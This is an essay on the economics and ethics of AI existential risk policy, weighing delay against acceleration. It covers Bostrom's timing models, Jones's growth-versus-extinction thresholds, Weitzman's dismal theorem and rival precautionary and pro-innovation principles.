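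Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but not all of them. A few people would then have destroyed cities, whatever everyone else wanted.

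Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

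Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as any disaster at least as bad as one that kills 15 per cent of people or halves the world economy for more than a decade. Humanity might recover from such a disaster and learn from it. The claim that a single mistake could be final therefore needs a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe.

Nielsen adds that the danger of an invention depends partly on what people have already invented. A long-range missile is less dangerous if a working missile shield comes first. He calls a cheap and simple method of causing catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and calls it dominant if no defence against it would work. The only protection against a dominant recipe is not to discover it. Nielsen thinks people will probably find recipes for ruin some day under present institutions, but he admits that this is partly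 an intuition that physicists tend to have and economists don't.

Bostrom's general remedy is real-time worldwide surveillance, perhaps set up before the dangerous invention arrives. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that there are such inventions, which Bostrom calls black balls, but doubts that state surveillance on this scale would help. If the surveillance led to the totalitarianism that Deutsch fears, that mistake could also be impossible to undo.

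### Delay cannot be undone either

Delaying a technology can also cause irreversible harm, because people whom it might have saved die in the meantime. Sunstein gives a milder example, in which a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska means that nobody can use the oil in those years. For AI, the loss could be much larger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing AI to a risky operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

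Suppose that people alive now can expect another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it arrives and goes well. If it kills everyone at once with probability x, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If successful AI would give people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit drops to about 33 per cent.

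Both limits compare building AI now with never building it, but it could also be delayed temporarily. About 170,000 people die each day, which is some 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths from its first day, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than it would let die. For someone who shares Alexander's estimate of 20 per cent, a fall to 19.2 per cent would be enough.

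In Bostrom's more detailed models, which count years of life, the best choice is usually no delay or a delay of less than ten years. Longer delays make sense when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AI reaches roughly human ability, then pausing briefly before full use. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent".

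Much of this disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be justified if future people count too. Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that there is little reason to hurry technologies such as nanotechnology, because if they work, people can have them for billions of years. But a 70-year-old with cancer has a very good reason to hurry, since they could die before a delayed technology arrives.

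Bostrom's argument shows that there are irreversible losses on both sides. It doesn't show that a rule learned from recoverable mistakes also works for irreversible ones, and Bostrom doesn't rely on such a rule. He instead compares risks that supporters of the rule say nobody can estimate.

An irreversible loss also differs from an irreversible policy. A society that delays AI for a year loses people it can never bring back, but unlike an extinct society, it can change its mind the next year. This difference disappears if temporary restrictions become permanent, for example because the agency that enforces them resists being closed. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 50 and going ahead 20. A 20 per cent chance that the government can never lift its restriction reduces the value of waiting to 40, and waiting becomes the worse choice only when that chance is above 60 per cent. The possibility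 that restrictions become permanent is therefore a good reason to give them an end date, but a reason to reject them only if it is quite likely or if waiting has little benefit.

### The risk of standing still

A society that stops developing technology could still die out, from an engineered pandemic or an asteroid that it never learned to deflect. This reply is stronger than the one about deaths during a delay, because it shows that stopping also carries a risk of extinction. Bostrom summarises a version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the danger for a while but end this period sooner, and so improve the chance of long-run survival.

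Suppose that AI would cause extinction with a probability of 10 per cent if people built it now, and that each year of safety work lowers the remaining risk by a twentieth. Other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which AI would remove. The first year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points and adds about 0.1 points from the other dangers, so waiting reduces the total risk. It stops doing so after about 32 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 2 per cent. If the other dangers carried a risk of 1 per cent a year instead, even the first year of waiting would raise the total risk.

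The reply shows that we can't assume refusing a technology is safe, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban. It gives weaker support to permissionless innovation, because a government can slow AI while still funding defences against the other dangers, though this will become harder if AI comes to do most of the research. In the example, the right delay ranges from none to three decades depending on the size of the two risks, so a government that relies on this reply has to estimate both.

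### The problem with infinite stakes

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as religious believers because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Taleb and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to an infinite loss and run into the same problem. Almost any new product could conceivably lead to extinction, so if every probability above zero is decisive, a government has to forbid nearly all new products. But banning a product also has some chance of leading to ruin, so the ban's expected loss is infinite too, and the same rule forbids it.

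One way out is to choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, which requires estimates of both probabilities. Another is to ignore the smallest probabilities. Taleb and colleagues do this by treating some risks as practically zero and reserving their principle for "genuine" ones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, defends maximin for AI by arguing that the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". Officials who call a risk "genuine" or "nontrivial" are roughly estimating that p is above some lower limit. Sunstein, who mentions AI as a possible case in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, warns that maximin has serious problems even where nobody can assign probabilities.

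Treating the loss as finite also helps. If the loss L is a million times the benefit B, the break-even probability is about one in a million, so a new breakfast cereal with a one in a trillion chance of ending the world is well within the acceptable range. The difficulty returns if we count 10⁴⁵ future lives, as in one of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, because L is then so large that almost any probability of catastrophe outweighs the benefit.

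Tomasik shows how a one-sided burden of proof fails even in ordinary cases. Suppose early tests suggest a 90 per cent chance that one pesticide causes cancer and a 40 per cent chance that another does. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise has to treat the two alike. Tomasik prefers to use expected values, and thinks this approach still justifies great caution with unprecedented technologies.

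The Pascal problem refutes the rule that any possibility of ruin settles the matter. It doesn't refute the more modest objection that a record of recoverable mistakes gives no guidance on ones that can't be undone, because that objection doesn't depend on infinite losses or tiny probabilities. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than Hubinger's 10 per cent.

Governments cannot safely ignore each small risk, because small risks accumulate. If they permitted 10,000 technologies that each carried a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. They would need to limit the total risk. If the limit were 1 per cent for a century and 100 dangerous technologies appeared in that time, each would be allowed a risk of about 0.01 per cent, far below the 0.38 per cent that superforecasters gave for extinction through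 AI.

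## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

The 1 per cent limit in that example was arbitrary. Economists have tried to estimate how large a risk of extinction is worth accepting, using evidence about how much people value income and years of life. Their models can't be used to estimate p, but they give estimates of how large L is relative to B, which the break-even condition doesn't specify.

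### How much risk faster growth is worth

The best-known model is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied the returns to research with Summers). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but has a probability p of killing everyone as soon as people start using it. Society must either use it or give it up permanently.

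Jones measures how well off people are with a utility function, a formula that gives a number for each level of consumption. Death counts as zero. The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With c for consumption per person, measured so that the average American has 1 today, the formulas for two values of γ are

γ = 1: utility = 6 + log c

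γ = 2: utility = 7 − 1/c

Both utility functions equal 6 today, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. When γ is 1, utility rises without limit as people get richer. When γ is 2, it never exceeds 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now.

To add up the future, Jones discounts it by 1 per cent a year and assumes that another 1 per cent of people die each year, which makes 2 per cent in all. A constant utility of 7 is then worth 7/0.02, or 350. The part to subtract, 1/c, shrinks as consumption grows, so faster growth makes its total smaller. For γ = 2 the totals are

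without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

Using the AI is better if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, that is, if p is below 4.9 per cent. In the break-even condition, L is 325 and B is 16.7, so L is about 19.5 times B. This ratio is far below the ratios of a thousand or a million in the opening section, mainly because discounting gives people in the distant future almost no weight.

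Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ (using 1.01 in place of 1), for an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and for an AI that also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable p.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
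| about 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The first two columns show that the acceptable risk falls sharply when extra consumption loses value quickly. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) illustrates this loss of value by noting that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and wonders whether entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than other people. Jones finds the results for γ = 1 unappealing because they imply that society should accept almost certain extinction for a chance at infinite wealth. Much of the research in economics uses values of γ above 1.

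AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. If AI brought 10 per cent growth but did not lengthen lives, a government that accepted this estimate would go ahead with AI if γ were 2 and refuse if it were 3.

Smaller benefits also lower the acceptable risk. If AI raised growth only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, as Cowen expects, the threshold for γ = 2 would be about 0.85 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly therefore has less reason to accept a given risk, though they may also think the risk is smaller. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous.

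### Running the AI for a while

In a simpler version of the model, the danger lasts as long as people use the AI, and society chooses when to stop. Each extra year brings growth of g and a risk δ of extinction. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption, another year of AI is worth having as long as

g > δ × v

Suppose growth, g, is 10 per cent a year and the extinction risk, δ, is 1 per cent a year. People should then stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10. It starts at 6. For γ = 1, v equals 6 + log c, so they should stop once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. For γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so they should stop once consumption is 57 per cent higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, they should never start for either value of γ, because v is already above the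 threshold of 5. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up".

The same condition explains why rich and poor people may disagree about AI. For γ = 2, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 per cent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 per cent. But the formula can't be right for very poor people, because utility falls below zero when c is less than one seventh, which implies that anyone living on less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead.

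### Why longer lives raise the limit

An AI that cures diseases changes the result because extra years of life don't lose value in the model as extra consumption does. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount from 2 to 1.5 per cent. For γ = 2 the value of using the AI becomes

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

and 1 − 325/458 gives the 29 per cent in the table. L is now only about 2.4 times B. Jones's slides put it bluntly: each person dies of cancer or dies from AI, and only the total risk matters.

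In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it if AI also lengthens lives. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, much lighter discounting cuts the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent in the first case. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation also lives longer. Jones gives a simpler example without discounting. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, it doubles the number of life-years in every future century, and a utilitarian would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to get it.

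That example depends on the choice being now or never. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI could also double lifespans a few decades later, using the risky AI now would bring the gain forward only by those decades, and people in later centuries would lose almost nothing from the delay. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting until the risk falls. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and he notes that many people would disagree.

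Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code had produced wrong results, and that with the code corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

A government that allows AI can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that would kill roughly 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

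American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones builds a model on this reasoning, in which people face a one-off risk of extinction after ten years and can spend part of their income to reduce it. The standard case assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable half.

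In this case the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best amount falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best amount reaches zero at an initial risk of about 0.24 per cent. These figures give no weight to future generations.

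Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0 to 2 per cent. In a January interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said that the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was negligible or the money would have done no good. Jones suggested spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He mentioned a tax on the chips used for AI as one way to raise the money.

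The weakest assumption is how much safety the money would buy, the quantity d from the opening section. The response to Covid doesn't help estimate d, because officials knew that keeping people apart slows a virus, whereas researchers don't know how much it would cost to make a superintelligent system safe. But spending on safety doesn't require anyone to stop innovating, so a supporter of the innovation principle could accept Jones's conclusion.

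### When growing faster is safer

Jones's first paper treats a world without AI as safe from extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that dangerous technology already exists, and gives two reasons why faster growth might lower the total risk. The paper sets out in full the "time of perils" argument that Bostrom summarised.

First, if technology advances faster, civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose that, at the present pace, civilisation faces a century of danger with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of catastrophe over the century is about 39 per cent. If technology advanced twice as fast, the period would last 50 years and the chance would be about 22 per cent.

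The second reason is that richer societies pay more for safety. Pollution often rises as a country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to value clean air over extra goods (the environmental Kuznets curve). Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect existential risk to follow the same pattern. As people get richer, they become willing to give up much more to stay alive, which is also why Jones's model implies caution. For γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption. Growth therefore brings forward the time when people make the world safe.

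In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. This is the best economic argument for a general preference for innovation, because it takes extinction into account.

But the result does depend on the kind of risk. If doubling the pace of technology more than doubles the yearly risk in the example, total risk goes up. As with Bostrom's urn, moving faster also doesn't reduce a danger that comes from the step itself, and the first launch of a superintelligent AI may be such a danger. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for the possibilities that acceleration adds to risk directly and that policy fails, though they think these effects would have to be extreme to reverse the result.

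Policy failure may not be so rare. Jones's estimates imply that governments and companies spend far too little on AI safety, even though Americans are richer than ever. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version from 2019, includes the objection that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The 2024 argument is also about speeding up all technology equally, not about a race in which AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers learn to control them.

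### Going slowly while the damage is unknown

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a technology that may prove harmful, where society learns about the harm over time. They find that people should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

Suppose that people start with a 20 per cent credence that a technology is harmful, and that if it is, the harm would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming apparent each year. After five years without trouble, their credence should fall to about 7.6 per cent, and after ten years to about 2.6 per cent. Industries that adopt the technology late therefore take a smaller risk than those that adopt it early. The value of waiting for information is again quasi-option value, here applied to a whole economy.

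One surprising result is that if the possible damage is large and proportional to how productive the technology is, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. If a rapidly improving technology turns out to be dangerous, the harm it can do also grows rapidly, so people stand to lose more by relying on it before they know whether it is safe. Under these assumptions, rapid progress in AI would be a reason for slower adoption, although most supporters of innovation conclude the opposite.

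Companies will adopt the technology too fast if other people bear part of the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best remedy in the model may be a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Using another model, the economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, a conclusion closer to permissionless innovation. Liability is a sensible way to deal with a faulty medical chatbot, but like insurance, it is useless after an extinction.

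### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman found that standard cost-benefit analysis can fail entirely when the worst outcomes are bad enough. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose a disaster might cut consumption to a tenth of today's level, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on, and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before. For γ = 2, each tenfold fall also makes an extra pound 100 times as valuable to the people living through it. Each step therefore adds ten times as much to the expected value of that pound as the one before, and the total is infinite. Society should then give up almost everything it has today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future. If each further fall were only a thousandth as likely as the last, the total would be finite.

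Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail. Weitzman argued that ignorance tends to produce it, because people with little data can't rule out that the world varies much more than they have seen. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about distrust of models, but Weitzman derived the infinite value from standard economic tools.

Nordhaus, whose work on climate economics Weitzman was challenging, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if that value were unlimited, since they accept a small chance of death every time they cross a road. The economist Robert Pindyck added that if the value has a limit, a thin tail can justify as much spending on prevention as a fat one.

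Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit and suggested basing it on the value people place on their lives, but warned that the answer would be very sensitive to the limit chosen. Jones's models have such a limit because they count death as zero instead of minus infinity, so they produce definite thresholds. The dismal theorem also shares a practical difficulty with Pascal's argument, since many dangers could have fat tails.

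### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper, discussed above for its comparison with risky surgery, also calculates how long to wait. Suppose that safety work lowers the risk of extinction at a rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m that would fall to n after a successful launch. The delay that gives people now alive the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × log(p × (m + r) / (m − n))

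where a result below zero means launching at once. If p is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. Bostrom sets m at 0.025 and n at 0.0007, which gives a delay of eight months. The table shows how the best delay changes if people discount future years by 3 per cent, and if life after the launch is also twice as good. The figures come from Bostrom's tables.

| Initial risk and yearly safety progress | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
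|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch at once |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once |
| 80%, falling by 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that people might gain. In the third row, it changes the answer from an immediate launch to a 29-year delay, but a modest change in the expected quality of life makes an immediate launch the answer again.

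The model also overstates how fast people will die in the next few years. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75 per cent, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged. With that rate in the formula, the best delay in the first row rises from eight months to about 11 years. Allowing for people's ageing in the meantime would shorten the delay slightly.

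Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause comes from a longer version of the model. In this version, he assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, so a few months of waiting then are worth more than the same months now. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, a government should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, instead of fixing a date. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early and discrediting a later one, or pushing the work into secret military programmes.

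Mowshowitz criticises the paper in thezvi's *AI #156 Part 2*, under the heading "A Very Bad Paper", mainly because it gives no weight to anyone not yet born. On that view, people should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life each. He also rejects the assumption of 1,400-year lives and cites a poll in which most people would accept a risk of less than 1 per cent. The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that even people who care only about those now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as more years of life.

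Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. That answers the charge that he recommends a 97 per cent gamble, but it also means the results alone can't determine what governments should do. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström adds that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Even among people now alive, no single launch date is best for everyone, because old and sick people would gain most from an early launch and young people from a later one.

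### What this does to the innovation principle

A government that favours innovation by default will reach the same decision about AI as these models if extra wealth stays valuable as people get richer, if AI greatly lengthens lives, or if danger accumulates mainly with time. It will reach the opposite decision from the models if extra wealth quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer and AI brings few medical gains, or if waiting would reveal or reduce the danger. A government that applies the principle to AI takes a position on all of these questions, even if it has not examined them.

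Supporters of the principle can reply that the models' inputs are as uncertain as p(doom). Jones's limits run from 1.9 to 95 per cent, a wider range than the gap between most published estimates of the risk. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. A calculation with this many uncertain inputs may do worse than a simple rule, just as the investment models did worse than an equal split.

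The reply is right that the yearly risks, the effect of safety spending and the rate of safety progress are mostly guesses. It is less convincing about the value of a life and γ, because economists can study the extra pay people demand for dangerous work and how they choose between a safe income and a larger but uncertain one. But that evidence comes from small changes. A worker who accepts a one in 10,000 chance of death for higher pay reveals little about what benefits would justify a one in ten chance that everyone dies.

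Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't justify going ahead, just as uncertainty about p doesn't, and some conclusions hold across a wide range of inputs. In Jones's model, if γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth doesn't by itself justify a risk above about 7 per cent. Anyone who would go ahead at Hubinger's 10 per cent therefore needs to argue that AI will save a great many lives and that people couldn't save them more safely.

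## When principles conflict, and rules with an exception for catastrophe

A government that distrusts these models could go back to a general rule, but the rule can replace estimates only if officials can work out from it what to do. Critics doubt that they can do so from either strong precaution or a general preference for innovation.

### Why strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein argues, first in the article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and later in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the precautionary principle is incoherent because every choice carries risks, including the choice to take precautions. He is criticizing a strong version of the principle, which requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

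Long trials of new medicines protect patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. Genetically modified crops might damage the environment, but a ban might deprive poor people of cheap and nutritious food. In both cases the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both going ahead and imposing the restriction, so a regulator can't use it to choose.

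One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. Some researchers think expensive rules also cause deaths by making people poorer, and estimate one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent. By those estimates, the stricter limit would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year, so its net effect could range from about 99 lives saved to about 23 lost. Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimates, and other researchers dispute them. But strong precaution doesn't require proof of harm, so a disputed risk is enough to rule out both the stricter limit and the looser one.

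The same thing happens with AI. Developing it might kill everyone, and delaying it might leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume nature is harmless. Countries are therefore cautious about different things. Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

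Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein has attacked a version few people hold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most versions apply only to severe harm, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer for asbestos, but it works less well for AI, because people on both sides say the other side's policy could end in extinction.

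### Why "innovation is good" doesn't set the order

A general preference for innovation has a similar problem, because methods for making technology safe are innovations too. Leaded petrol and the catalytic converter were both innovations, but lead ruined the converters. The American government couldn't favour both, and it couldn't have used the principle that innovation is good to choose between them.

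An AI company with a limited supply of chips can use them to train a larger model or to find out whether its current model deceives people. Either project might produce an innovation. The order in which innovations arrive also affects the risk. Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it before anyone can monitor it reliably, and a 1 per cent chance if the monitoring comes first. Society gets both innovations either way, but releasing the system first makes a catastrophe ten times as likely.

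Restrictions can also produce innovation. When governments agreed to limit CFCs, they gave companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. Someone who wants more innovation might therefore support a rule that bars companies from selling AI systems they can't monitor.

The two principles don't fail in quite the same way, though. Nobody can obey a rule that forbids every option, but permissionless innovation is coherent because officials can follow it by leaving innovators alone. Its supporters can say that markets will determine which technologies come first. Markets often do this well when customers bear the harm. Airlines, for example, want safe aircraft partly because passengers avoid dangerous ones. Customer pressure is much weaker when the danger falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

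### Differential development and d/acc

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed an answer he called differential technological development. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, they should promote vaccines, sensors and diagnostic tests, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they may be able to change the order in which they invent things.

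Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea, d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air to stop pandemics and software that is harder to hack. Unlike supporters of worldwide surveillance, he also wants defences that don't concentrate power.

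A government can do much of this without estimating p. To justify funding air filters, it only has to judge that they help people resist a pandemic more than they help anyone start one. It can also pay for defences without banning anything, so a supporter of permissionless innovation could accept most of d/acc.

Some technologies are much harder to classify. Safety researchers helped develop a way of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly so that the models would do what people intended. The method also made chatbots far more useful, which attracted money for more powerful models. Whether the method has made the world safer depends on which effect was larger.

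Slowing a dangerous technology is also harder to justify than funding a defence against it, because people go without the technology's benefits during the delay. Officials have to estimate how much danger the delay removes, which is the quantity d from the opening section. If no defence is possible, the government again has to decide whether to restrict the technology itself.

### Proactionary and permissionless rules

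The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in the 2000s as a reply to precaution. It calls for protecting people's freedom to innovate while "thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". More also wants officials to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and to match the restriction to the probability and size of the harm, so his principle still uses estimates of probability. It mainly shifts the burden of justification to people who want restrictions.

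Thierer treats More's principle, the innovation principle and permissionless innovation as names for one idea, which is that innovation should be innocent until proven guilty. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he prefers to deal with most harm after it occurs, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. He quotes a definition of the innovation principle by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who hold that "the vast majority of new innovations are beneficial and pose little risk". That estimate may well be right for innovations as a whole, but officials still have to decide whether a particular technology belongs to the dangerous minority.

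Thierer also cites Thomas Aquinas's observation that a captain whose highest aim was to preserve the ship would keep it in port for ever. This is a good argument for letting ships sail, partly because other ships remain if one sinks, so it applies less well to technologies that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe.

Thierer does make an exception, reserving the most extreme precautions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks that autonomous weapons already meet this standard and some police uses of profiling software may too, but that the vast majority of AI products don't.

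The scope of the exception depends on whether a harm has to meet all of these tests or only one. Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent is not "highly probable", but extinction is irreversible and catastrophic. If one test is enough, the exception could cover advanced AI. If a harm must always be highly probable, it probably doesn't. Thierer's use of "or" suggests that one test is enough, but he also says that critics must prove their case with a risk analysis that weighs costs and benefits. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability can't provide that analysis, and can't use one to reject the exception either.

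Andreessen's 2023 essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, makes no exception for catastrophe. He describes "existential risk" and the precautionary principle as slogans in a long campaign against technology, and writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He also holds that more technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology creates. That is a reason to build defences against AI, but not a reason to build them before the systems they are meant to defend against.

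| Rule | Default | What can override the default |
|---|---|---|
| More's proactionary principle | Go ahead | A restriction that matches the probability and size of the harm |
| Thierer's permissionless innovation | Go ahead | Harm that is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Speed up | No exception for catastrophe |
| Buterin's d/acc | Speed up defensive technology | A judgement that a technology helps attackers more |

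### Precaution only against catastrophe

Some supporters of precaution have narrowed their rule to avoid Sunstein's objection. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did so in 2006 by limiting maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example in his essay *‘We simply do not know’*. In it, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B.

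Gardiner adapted his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable when

1. people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance meets these conditions, and that climate change does too, because countries can afford to cut emissions and the possible damage is enormous. *There is no core to precaution* replies that no single rule can capture precaution, and points to the variety of precautionary practices in navigation.

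AI clearly meets the first condition if the opponents of p(doom) are right. Whether it meets the second depends on what AI would bring. If extra consumption quickly loses value, as in some of Jones's cases, people might reasonably care little about it, but they would care much more about a cure for cancer. As for the third condition, maximin can guarantee an acceptable minimum only if refusing AI is safe. If humanity could also die out without AI, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

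Sunstein objects that Gardiner's rule risks being trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they can do so at almost no cost. In the hard cases they would have to give up a lot, and the second condition fails. Without that condition, the rule is far too expensive. If a country faced 20 possible catastrophes and could remove each one for 5 per cent of its income, following maximin would use up all its income, leaving nothing for dangers that were less terrible but almost certain.

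Sunstein nevertheless supports a limited rule of this kind. In the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he calls it the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and applies it to catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can state. In his later essay, he also asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and what people would lose by avoiding that worst case.

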